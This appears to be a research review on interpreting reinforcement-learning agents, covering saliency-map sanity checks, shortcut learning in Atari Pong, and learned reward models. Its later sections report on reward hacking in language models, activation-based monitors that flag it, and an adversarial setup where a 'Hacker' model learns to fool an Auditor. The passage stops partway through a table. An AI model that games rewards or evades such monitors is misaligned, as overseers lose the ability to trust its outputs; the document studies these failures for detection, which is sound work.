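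Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. This is a fair summary of the evidence, but it is easy to overstate. Maier and colleagues write that the explanations "do not hold up", although Atrey and colleagues tested only three readings, and one of those partly succeeded. Untested readings may still be correct, including Greydanus and colleagues' account of the kill shot.

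### Whether the map depends on what the network learned

A map can also mislead because of how the method draws it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a check that replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and draws the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't show what the network learned. They randomised the weights of image classifiers one layer at a time, starting from the output. In a second check, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared the maps with those of normally trained networks.

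Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, the method Weitkamp and colleagues used, passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed even when the whole network was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no learning.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the input gave a mixed result, and a small example shows why. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the trained network's gradients are 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and −0.2. The products are 0, 0, 0.9 and −0.2. With random gradients of −0.7, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.6, they are 0, 0, −0.4 and 0.6. The signs flip, but both maps highlight the same two bright pixels and leave the dark ones blank. Adebayo and colleagues found this pattern in real networks, where the outline of a bird stayed visible after they randomised several blocks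 of layers. Most Atari games show bright objects on a black background, so such a map would highlight the objects whatever the agent had learned.

Layer-wise relevance propagation has a similar weakness. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows that relevance maps also kept the structure of a bird after several blocks of the network were randomised. A single pinball map in which the ball and the pipes light up is therefore weak evidence of learning. Curves over training, which Lapuschkin and colleagues and Beylier and colleagues both measured on fixed frames, are more reliable. Beylier and colleagues included such curves in their framework partly in response to the randomisation check.

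Later work has mostly confirmed the original findings. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that, among the methods it tested, all those that leave gradients unmodified react to randomised weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the check on a new kind of image classifier. But passing the check is only a minimum requirement. It shows that a map depends on the network, but a person can still misread the map.

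### Whether attention weights explain decisions

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, questioned whether built-in attention weights explain a network's predictions, even though these weights seem to avoid the problems above because the network uses them. In networks that process text, they found that the weights correlated only weakly with two other measures of a word's importance, its gradient and the effect of leaving it out. They also shuffled the attention weights of trained networks, then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction nearly unchanged, and often found some. If two very different sets of weights lead to nearly the same prediction, it is hard to claim that either set is the reason for it.

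Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this is the wrong test. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, but a network has to produce its weights for all texts by one learned rule. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention. They also proposed passing the weights to a simple diagnostic network to see whether the weights improve its predictions. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the alternative weights did not work as reliably as those learned normally. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to extend this training method to answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not produce different weights for these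 tasks.

Neither side established whether attention weights explain decisions in general. That seems to depend on the task and the network, so it has to be checked for each agent. In the driving study, a higher weight on other road users could mean that the agent's decisions depend on them, or it could be one of several sets of weights that produce the same decision. Removing a vehicle from the input, as suggested earlier, would distinguish these two possibilities.

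### Tests that can mislead as well

The result of an intervention can depend on how the researcher removes something, so an intervention isn't automatically a good test. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, showed this with a network that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed image patches in the order given by each saliency method and measured how quickly the network lost confidence. If a method is good, removing patches in its order should lower confidence faster than removing them at random, which gives a smaller area under the confidence curve.

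When patches were replaced with extreme black values, random removal scored 0.355 and the six saliency methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so the methods looked almost no better than random removal. When the network was made to skip the patches instead, random removal scored 0.512 and the best two methods scored 0.336. The black patches had probably confused the network wherever they were. The test covered only one task and a network with 57% accuracy, but the same concern applies to games. A Pong agent that fails after someone paints a black square over the ball may be reacting to the square rather than to the loss of the ball.

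Maier and colleagues want to test saliency methods on a system whose workings are fully known. They rebuilt the Atari console as differentiable software that reproduces 64 games exactly. A researcher can use a saliency method to identify which byte of memory controls a pixel, then check the result against the correct answer. So far they have demonstrated this only on the path from the joystick to the screen. The approach can show that a method is unreliable, but it provides no ground truth for a trained agent, because the agent's network remains as opaque as before.

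### From a map to a tested claim

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating every reading in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. The claim about behaviour is the most useful part because it can turn out to be wrong. A full test of the kill shot reading could go as follows.

1. **State the hypothesis.** The agent plays a memorised series of moves and does not use the ball's position while the ball approaches. The rival hypothesis is that it tracks the ball, partly from memory.
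2. **Predict the effect of an intervention.** Suppose the ball's path changes in mid-flight so that it arrives six pixels lower. A memorised routine would take the paddle to the old position, while an agent that tracks the ball would move it about six pixels lower as well.
3. **Run it.** The researcher saves the game at many points before a kill shot and changes the ball's path in the game itself. The frames then look normal, and the agent's memory receives the new path too. The change should be small enough that such a ball could occur in ordinary play.
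4. **Compare with a control.** The agent continues from the same saved points with the path unchanged, which shows how much its paddle varies anyway. A second control changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the displayed score. Agents trained with varied ball paths should pass the test, and if they fail it too, the intervention is probably at fault.

The claim that the agent overfitted to its opponent needs to be tested against a different opponent, because an agent could track the ball perfectly and still rely on one opponent's habits. The agent would have to lose more to the new opponent than agents trained against several opponents do, since a lower score alone could mean that the new opponent is better.

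## A Pong shortcut that importance maps could not settle

Researchers have also changed the game to find out how Pong agents locate the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, concluded that agents that easily beat the built-in opponent locate the ball largely from the position of the opponent's paddle. They first noticed this in an agent that follows readable rules. In one game situation, it chose its move from the vertical distance between the paddles and largely ignored the ball's position.

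### Why the opponent's paddle is good enough

The built-in opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay. To measure how closely, Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The correlation was 99.6%.

With a correlation of 0.996, predicting the ball's height from the height of the opponent's paddle gives a typical error of roughly $\sqrt{1-0.996^2}\approx0.089$ times the standard deviation of the ball's height. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 156 pixels, that standard deviation is 45 pixels, so the typical error is about 4 pixels. The agent's paddle reaches 8 pixels either side of its centre, so an agent that kept level with the opponent would meet the ball most of the time. The correlation might be lower in skilled play, where the agent hits more shots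 that the opponent can't reach.

Reward gives the agent little reason to prefer the ball to the paddle, because the two inputs almost always agree. In the two-input model, inputs that always agree gain weight at the same rate. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the paddle is the more reliable cue because the ball flickers on the screen. This is plausible for agents that learn from pixels, but the rule-based agents received object positions that software had read from the console's memory, so the flicker may not have affected them.

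### Why the map fits both strategies

Delfosse and colleagues also drew importance maps, another name for saliency maps, for agents trained with PPO and DQN. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. This looks like what a good player needs, but it fits the shortcut equally well:

| Object | Possible use by an agent that tracks the ball | Possible use by an agent with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
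| Ball | Its height shows where to move | Its horizontal distance shows when to move |
| Opponent's paddle | Its height shows where to aim | Its height shows where to move |
| Own paddle | Its height shows how far to move | Its height shows how far to move |

The map can't separate the two columns, for four reasons:

1. A saliency score belongs to a place on the screen.
2. An object at that place has several properties. The ball's pixels carry its height, its distance from the paddle and, over several frames, its speed. The map merges the influence of all of these.
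3. Most maps leave out the direction of the effect. When the opponent's paddle moves up, one agent may move up to follow it and another may move down to aim away from it. Both responses can produce the same score.
4. More frames from ordinary play don't help. The ball and the opponent are nearly always level, so an agent that follows either one makes nearly the same moves.

The attention profiles from two-ball Pong have the same limitation.

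### Hiding or freezing the opponent

To tell the two strategies apart, Delfosse and colleagues tested trained agents in a version where the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In the ordinary game, the pixel-based PPO agents won by 16.4 points on average and the rule-based agents by 17.2. With the opponent hidden, both dropped to about the level of random play, which loses by 20.7 points in the ordinary game. The DQN agents' scores fell similarly.

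Hiding the opponent also produces images the agents have never seen, so they might fail for that reason alone. In a second version, called LazyEnemy, the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. This should make the game easier, because the opponent starts from a worse position when the ball comes back.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran this version with six kinds of pixel-based agent and a group of people. In the table, the last column gives the change in the margin over random play, calculated from their scores:

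| Player | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

The PPO agents went from winning about 21–3 to losing about 6–21. C51, i-DQN and MDQN are variants of DQN, while IMPALA trains a policy and a critic from many games played in parallel.

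Blüml and colleagues write that deep agents rely on shortcuts regardless of the algorithm, but IMPALA is an important exception in Pong, where it hardly needed the opponent to move. They say that only IMPALA had a more complex network, which could explain the difference, but according to their appendix, the PPO agents had an IMPALA-style network too. Two PPO variants that received masks of the objects instead of the full picture also still played well, with scores falling from 18 and 19 to 12. The shortcut is therefore common but avoidable, and the form of the input seems to affect it even when the reward stays the same.

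### Simplified versions of 17 games

The LazyEnemy version belongs to HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on Atari games. Its developers can't edit the games' code, so they overwrite values in the console's memory while the game runs. Blüml and colleagues took agents trained only on the original games and tested them on 32 variations of 17 games, with 30 episodes per setting. They trained the PPO agents themselves and obtained most of the others from public collections.

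| Change to the game | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Boxing: the player's figure is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

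In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road, so stationary cars should make the task trivial. Even IMPALA lost more than half of its performance on ten of the 15 variations also given to people.

Some changes did no harm. DQN agents scored about four times as high in Star Gunner when the flying enemies stood still. In Breakout, making all the bricks red did not lower the DQN agents' score, which went from 123 to 144. Beylier and colleagues, however, had found that recolouring the bricks ruined their agents' score. The outcome may depend on the new colour, since both groups' agents received greyscale pictures.

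### A drop in score is not yet a shortcut

Blüml and colleagues caution that a lower score on a changed game does not prove that an agent learned the wrong strategy, because the agent may adapt badly. They therefore chose changes that simplify the game. If people do at least as well after a change, the new game is presumably no harder, so the researchers attribute an agent's failure to what it learned.

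This argument rules out greater difficulty as an explanation, but not unfamiliarity. People recognise a parked car, but a Freeway agent has never encountered one in training, so its network may produce useless outputs even if it hadn't learned any particular shortcut. The Boxing agents evidently depended on the colour of their own figure, but this doesn't show that they had learned an unintended strategy.

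The human comparison is also weaker than it looks. The final data covered 128 people across 15 games, or about nine per game. Everyone played the changed version last, so some of their improvement could come from practice. In Pong, participants still lost heavily after the change, and the confidence intervals for their scores on the two versions overlap.

For Pong, the evidence for a shortcut is stronger because the researchers had a specific explanation before they froze the opponent. Recording where the agent moves its paddle would make the test sharper still. Suppose the agent aims for the height

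$$y_{\text{target}}=a\,y_{\text{ball}}+b\,y_{\text{opponent}},\qquad a+b=1$$

In ordinary play, the two heights nearly coincide, so every choice of $a$ and $b$ gives almost the same target. If a researcher moves the opponent's paddle 20 pixels away from the ball, the target shifts by $20b$ pixels. An agent with $b=1$ misses the ball, which passes 12 pixels beyond the edge of its paddle. An agent with $b=0.3$ is off by only 6 pixels and still returns the ball, so its partial reliance on the opponent would not show in its score. An agent that is only confused by the altered picture should show no consistent shift towards the opponent. Neither paper reports this measurement.

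### Agents that decide from named concepts

Delfosse and colleagues propose a different kind of agent, which they call a Successive Concept Bottleneck Agent, or SCoBot. A *concept bottleneck* forces all the information behind a decision through a list of quantities with human-readable names. The agent works in three stages:

1. Software finds the objects in the picture and lists their properties, such as position, size and colour.
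2. Fixed formulas calculate relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance from the paddle to the ball.
3. A small network learns from reward to choose actions using these values. A further algorithm then turns the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

In a skiing game, for example, the tree steered right because the skier was more than 15 pixels from the left flag horizontally. Such a rule shows which property the agent uses and how, which a saliency map can't do. A person can also delete a concept and retrain the agent without it.

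In Pong, the researchers gave new agents no information about the opponent. These agents won by 17.5 points on average, compared with 17.2 for agents that had this information, and they could also play when the opponent was invisible. This shows that agents don't need the opponent's position to play well against this program, but not why the earlier agents failed, because hiding the opponent can't affect an agent that never received information about it.

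Delfosse and colleagues also added a reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball's height. They observed that these agents did not rely on the opponent, but they give no scores. This result needs a fuller test, because rewarding an agent for staying level with the ball is nearly the same as rewarding it for staying level with an opponent that follows the ball.

### Repairing rewards in Kangaroo and Skiing

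Delfosse and colleagues changed the reward in two other games. In one of them, Kangaroo, the aim according to the game's documentation is for a mother kangaroo to climb to her captive joey. They call its reward ill-defined because punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points than the rescue. Agents trained with an added reward for progress towards the joey completed the level.

These agents also scored higher, with 4,050 points compared with 2,777 for concept-based agents without guidance and 790 for pixel-based PPO agents. The agents that ignored the joey in this experiment may therefore have learned to punch instead because punching was easier to discover. HackAtari provides better evidence of a faulty reward. Its longer-trained PPO agents earned 13,525 points in the original game, far more than the guided agents, but none once the monkeys and coconuts were gone. The score is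 misspecified if the designer wants the agent to rescue the joey, because it ranks endless punching above a rescue.

Skiing is difficult for a different reason. The agent loses points for every second it takes, but the game penalises missed flags only at the end of the run, so the agent struggles to learn which earlier moves mattered. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the skier's distance to the two nearest flags, but this reward led the agent to an unintended strategy of stopping between them. After they added a reward for speed, the average score was −6,530, compared with −23,004 without guidance and −17,098 for random play. They describe this as reaching human scores, although it closes only about 83% of the gap between random play and the human score of −4,336.

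Readable rules make a fault easier to find, but someone still has to recognise it and choose a good fix. The method also depends on suitable concepts. The agents had nearly perfect object positions, and the researchers note that their concepts don't cover the layout of a maze. In HackAtari, SCoBots had the smallest overall drop of any agent, about 20%, but most changes to how a game works still hurt object-based agents badly.

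### Learning what causes what

Replacing pixels with objects does not break the correlation between the ball and the opponent. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) therefore tries to recover the game's own rules. Its tool, COMET, records the console's memory during play and searches for short formulas that link it to the objects on the screen. It might find that the ball's height equals one memory value minus 14, and that this value grows at each step by a second value, the ball's vertical speed. The search continues until it has a rule for every relevant value, and a language model then labels the values.

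The researchers extracted such models for Pong and Freeway from one game each, played by a person. In Pong, COMET correctly found the ball's horizontal and vertical speeds. But it relied on the same misleading correlation as the agents and used the ball's vertical speed as the opponent's speed, because the two match in most frames and the formula is simpler than the real rule for chasing the ball.

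Dillies and colleagues suggest either letting the tool change values in memory or having a language model choose the more sensible rule. They propose changing the ball's speed to see whether this directly alters how the opponent moves. Displacing the opponent would be another clear test. If the opponent only copies the ball's speed, the gap between them will remain, but if it chases the ball, the gap will close.

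COMET did not carry out such interventions or train an agent on its models, so its claim that a causal model protects agents from shortcuts is untested. The method also requires access to the environment's internal state, which is available in a simulator but not in the physical world.

### The same ambiguity in CoinRun

The moved coin described in the background section comes from the platform game CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues gave agents a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. When the researchers moved the coin away from the right-hand end of the level, the agents generally ran past it to the end, still avoiding enemies and obstacles.

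The coin still had some influence on the agents. They missed it less often than they would have if it were invisible and they could hit it only by chance. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

CoinRun is a clear case of goal misgeneralization because the agents remained competent. Pong is harder to classify. With the opponent hidden, the agents played no better than chance, which looks like a loss of capability. With the opponent frozen, an agent might be competently keeping level with the wrong object or moving aimlessly. Scores alone aren't enough to tell which, but the paddle measurement described above could be.

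Pong rewards winning points and CoinRun rewards reaching the coin, so neither game's reward was misspecified. The agents learned to rely on the wrong cue because it was almost indistinguishable from the right one during training. Reliance on an unwanted object is therefore not evidence of a bad reward, even when a perturbation test confirms that reliance. Kangaroo agents failed a test similar to the one used on the Pong agents, but Kangaroo's scoring did favour the wrong behaviour.

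A saliency map could be especially misleading in CoinRun. The coin sits beside the wall at the end of the level, so an agent seeking either one may rely on the same part of the image. Langosco and colleagues found that the policy and the critic had learned different proxies for the coin, so a map of the critic's output might highlight something that doesn't guide the agent's actions. In one of their maze experiments, agents trained to reach a yellow line later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and chose the gem 89% of the time. A map that highlighted the line in training could not have shown whether its colour or its shape mattered.

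To find out why an agent developed an unwanted dependence, researchers can keep the reward the same and vary the training situations. In Pong, they could freeze the opponent in a small share of training games, much as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of levels. If agents trained this way followed the ball even when the opponent was somewhere else, ambiguous training would explain the shortcut. In Kangaroo, varied levels alone would probably not lead agents to the joey as long as punching monkeys earned more reward.

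## Looking for a wrong reward inside reward models and larger agents

The points in CoinRun and Kangaroo follow fixed rules that a person can look up. Many other agents train on a *reward model*, a neural network that learns from examples or human judgements how much reward to give. Nobody can find a fault in such a network by reading its weights, so researchers have applied saliency methods to it to score how much each part of the input influences the reward.

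*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives good reasons to examine the reward separately from the agent. When an agent does badly, its behaviour alone doesn't show whether the reward model was wrong or the agent failed to learn from a good one. A goal can also be simpler than the behaviour that achieves it. For example, a passenger can predict that a driver will reach the airport without being able to predict any of the turns.

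### Testing a learned reward with altered pictures

Michaud and colleagues trained reward models to reproduce known rewards. In a small grid world, the agent earns a reward of 1 for covering a goal square, which appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The reward model receives pictures of the grid before and after each move. Because the agent hides the goal when covering it, a correct reward model must find the goal in the first picture and check whether the agent is on that square in the second.

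A gradient map showed that the model depended almost entirely on the second picture. The researchers suspected that it had learned a simpler rule, which gives 0 if a goal is visible after the move and 1 if none is. They tested this with pictures they made by hand:

| Change to the pictures | Correct reward | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent on one of them | 1 | close to 0 |
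| Many goals, with the agent on one of them | 1 | negative |

The results confirmed the suspicion, and the output evidently falls further when more goals are visible. With one goal, the wrong rule gives the right reward every time.

Despite the wrong rule, agents trained on the model's reward in a world with two goals did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. The model's output was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise, instead of 1 and 0, so reaching a goal still earned more than anything else. The rule would fail badly if the world contained an object that removed all the goals, because the model would reward the agent for touching it.

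Michaud and colleagues also trained reward models for two Atari games. Maps made by blurring parts of the screen showed that the Breakout model depended mainly on the ball and the Seaquest model on the displayed score. Seaquest's score display changes at the same moment as the reward, so any change in the digits reveals the reward, whereas Breakout's changes one step too late to help. When the researchers removed the display, the Breakout model's output stayed the same and the Seaquest model's output became much noisier, as the maps had suggested.

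The maps did not predict how well agents would learn from these models, however. The researchers trained PPO agents on the true and learned rewards and measured their points under the game's own scoring:

| Game | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score displayed | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score displayed | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 |

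Without the display, agents with the learned Seaquest reward scored 24% lower, and those with the learned Breakout reward scored 37% lower, although the Breakout reward did not depend on the display. Agents with the true reward also scored lower, so something other than the reward model must have contributed, perhaps variation between training runs. The table gives no measure of spread.

Michaud and colleagues attribute the gap between saliency maps and behaviour to how agents use rewards. Doubling every reward changes all the outputs but not the best policy, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best outcomes can change the policy completely. A saliency map doesn't distinguish these cases. A successor, *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024), uses whole altered trajectories instead of single handmade inputs, which brings it closer to what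 an agent's policy determines.

### Rewards learned from preferences

The grid-world models at least learned from the true reward. In practice, a reward model often learns from comparisons, where someone judges which of two pieces of behaviour is better. The usual model assumes that the probability of preferring trajectory $B$ to trajectory $A$ is

$$P(B\succ A)=\frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

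where $r$ is a trajectory's total reward. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this method on simulated robot arms. They generated the preferences from a known true reward instead of asking people. For each task, they trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons and then trained agents on its output, with three runs per condition:

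| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Agent's success with learned reward | Agent's success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Tien and colleagues call this *reward misidentification*, meaning that the learned reward predicts preferences well but leads to bad behaviour when an agent optimizes it. Poor agent training can't explain these failures, because the failing agents scored higher than the successful ones under all three learned rewards. The data were also less varied than the number of comparisons suggests, since all 52,326 pairs came from 324 trajectories.

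The feeding task shows how a reward model can predict comparisons accurately and still learn the wrong reward. Let $d$ be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. A correct reward for distance would be $-|d|$, but the model learned something closer to $d$. The two are equal in front of the mouth, where both give −10 at 10 centimetres. They differ only behind the mouth, where the correct reward falls with distance and the learned one keeps rising. Few training trajectories went there, so the comparisons rarely distinguished the two. The trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

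Tien and colleagues drew gradient maps that kept the sign of each gradient and showed how it changed over time. In the feeding task, the gradient for $d$ stayed positive after the spoon had passed the mouth, where it should have turned negative. An attention profile without signs would have missed this error, because it would have shown only that the reward depended on the distance to the mouth, which is the right feature.

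In the reaching task, the agent folded its arm and spun. The map showed only a slight positive gradient for the arm's angular velocity, a distractor that doesn't affect the true reward. The researchers therefore also plotted how much each input varied. For example, a gradient of 0.1 on a velocity that rises by 50 adds 5 to the learned reward, while a gradient of 2 on a distance that changes by 0.5 adds only 1. By spinning fast, the agent could make angular velocity its main source of learned reward despite the small gradient.

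The results of removing distractors from the reward model's input supported this reading. In the reaching task, the agent performed better as the reward model received fewer distractors. Removing them did not help in the feeding task, because the main error there involved a feature that mattered to the task.

The maps have two limits as a warning system. Tien and colleagues made them from the behaviour of agents already trained on the faulty reward, so the maps explained a known failure. A map made from the original feeding data would have looked mostly correct, because the spoon was nearly always in front of the mouth. A map also can't highlight information that the model never receives. When the researchers hid the state of the food from the reward model, the agent brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%.

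These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The reward networks in the robot tasks had only two hidden layers and took short lists of named measurements as input. Later work studied the same question with different methods. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) treats the same failure as a form of causal confusion, in which a model relies on correlations in its training data. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have looked for reward hacking inside language models, whose inputs don't come as a list of named features.

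### MITD and its claim about attention

*The Horcrux* (Sahoo and Junkin, 2025) makes the most direct claim that changing attention reduces reward hacking. Its system, MITD, has a planner that divides a task into subtasks, a coordinator that distributes them and several executors that carry them out. All are small networks in the style of GPT-2, an early language model. The experiment used only text, although the paper's full title mentions embodied AI. The researchers trained MITD on 1,000 samples from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with human preference labels, and tested it on 50 more.

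They report that dividing tasks into 12 to 25 steps made reward hacking 34% less frequent. In their conclusion, they add that masking or reweighting attention made the system rely less on misaligned features, while stronger interventions on its representations or gradients did not work consistently. The attention claim may be true, but they give no numbers or other evidence for it, and elsewhere they list switching off attention heads as future work.

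The 34% reduction is also weak evidence. Each category of hacking had between 0 and about 25 test samples, so it could mean 8 cases instead of 12. Sahoo and Junkin acknowledge that the number of steps is only correlated with hacking, and that they chose their detection thresholds on validation data.

Their attention diagrams are no more informative. The software draws an arrow from every position with an attention weight above 0.5, always to the position eight tokens later, so the arrows can't show where information went.

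### Monitors that read activations

Other researchers have used *activations* instead of attention. Activations are the numbers that a network's neurons output while it processes an input. An activation monitor learns which patterns accompany reward hacking. It can flag an answer, but unlike a saliency map, it doesn't show which part of the input led to that answer.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built such a monitor for language models:

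1. They fine-tuned Falcon3-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on mixtures of ordinary instructions and examples from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit the way an evaluator scores them. The share of hacking examples was 0, 5, 10, 50, 90 or 100%.
2. They recorded activations from the last four layers at every token and used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features.
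3. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish the 0% model from the 100% model.
4. They averaged the classifier's probabilities over tokens and layers, and flagged an answer if the average reached 0.5.

The models with intermediate mixtures were new to the monitor. To evaluate it, the researchers compared its decisions with GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers, using the F1 score:

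$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of hacks it caught, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of hacks it missed. For answers without written reasoning, the scores were:

| Hacking examples in training | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
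| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often each model hacked. If GPT-4o had labelled 80% of a model's answers as hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.89. If there were no hacks in the first row, the formula would give 0/0, so the perfect scores there may only reflect a convention.

The classifier also learned which model had produced the activations, not which answers were hacks. The monitor might therefore respond to any other effects of fine-tuning, such as a change in writing style. Comparing honest and hacking answers from the same model would test this.

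The monitor's main advantage is that it works while the model is still writing. When the models reasoned before answering, the estimated probability of hacking was highest early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's. A developer who stopped checking halfway through would therefore detect hacking better in Llama than in Qwen.

### Auditing a language model's reward

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines the reward model instead, using two networks trained against each other. The "Hacker", a language model, learns to write answers that score highly with a fixed reward model. The "Auditor" reads the reward model's activations just before its final output and estimates whether an answer is genuine. The Hacker also earns reward for escaping detection.

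The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. The genuine ones are answers that people preferred, checked against a measure of the task. The exploits are answers by the Hacker that pass a filter:

$$S=(1-C)\,G$$

$G$ measures how far the reward of the Hacker's answer exceeds that of the preferred answer, relative to the gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. $C$ measures how closely the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's answer matches the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one, in activation space. Suppose the rejected, preferred and Hacker's answers have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, so $G=1$. If $C=0.9$, the Hacker's answer resembles a better version of the preferred one and $S$ is 0.1. If $C=0.2$, its high reward has some other source and $S$ is 0.8.

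The researchers tested the Auditor on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high rewards. The reward model gave the two groups almost equal average scores, 0.91 and 0.89. GPT-4, which was given only the text, scored them 0.78 and 0.34, and the Auditor scored them 0.89 and 0.21. The reward model's activations therefore contained information about exploitation that its final score did not reflect.

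The Auditor did worse in another test, which measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a random genuine answer above a random exploit. Guessing gives 0.5. The Auditor averaged 0.82 across flattery, needlessly long answers and cheating on programming tests. The paper also reports error rates of 4 to 9% among high-reward answers. Those rates imply an AUC of at least 0.85, so the two results must come from different sets of answers, and 0.82 is the safer estimate.

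The Auditor also transfers only partly. The AUC was 0.75 to 0.77 when it was trained on flattery and tested on excessive length, or the reverse, but only 0.55 to 0.62 for transfer to or from programming. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss faults in the preference data themselves. If people consistently preferred flattering answers, the Auditor would learn to classify flattery as genuine.

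### Detecting hacking from behaviour alone

The detectors that Pan and colleagues proposed in 2022 use a *trusted policy*, which people have checked and found acceptable though not optimal, to classify another policy as acceptable or problematic. They need no activations or examples of hacking. The trusted policy came from a small or medium-sized network, because such networks earned reasonable true reward without hacking. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward only to evaluate the detectors.

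| Detector | What it reads | What someone must supply | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm and colleagues | Activations of the language model | Models trained with and without hacking examples | New kinds of hacking |
| Beigi and colleagues | Activations of the reward model | Preferred answers and exploits | Faults in the preferences |
| Pan and colleagues | Behaviour | A trusted policy | Hacking that resembles trusted behaviour, and good strategies that don't |

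The behavioural approach works better for cases like the circling boat than for cases like the agent that followed an expert partner. An activation monitor could help with the second kind of case, but only if its training examples included something similar. None of the three approaches identifies the object or cue behind a strategy, so they don't replace the attention profile.

### When the map becomes the reward

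A detector can also be used in training. Beigi and colleagues multiply the reward by a power of the Auditor's score, usually its square. With the square, an answer scoring 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one scoring 0.21 keeps about 4%. With Llama 3.1-8B, this reduced cheating on programming tests from 56.9% to 18.4%. But the agent can now also increase its reward by fooling the Auditor into giving a higher score. The researchers rely on the Auditor's earlier contest with the Hacker to prevent this.

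Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, reward attention itself. Their models answer questions about images and write out their reasoning first. For each training image, an annotation marks the relevant region with a box. Unlike methods that guide attention by differences in return, this one therefore depends on a person's view of what matters. The added reward is the share of saliency inside the box:

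$$R_{\text{saliency}}=\frac{\text{saliency inside the box}}{\text{saliency in the whole image}}$$

The map estimates how much each part of the image contributes to the answer by way of the written reasoning. It counts only direct contributions through the attention layers and drops negative ones, which makes it fast enough to compute during training. The full reward also includes points for a correct answer and the right format.

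Gong and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 8,080 images for this stage. For the larger model, they measured the average share of saliency inside the box, and how often the most salient point fell inside it:

| Model | Saliency inside the box | Most salient point inside the box |
|---|---|---|
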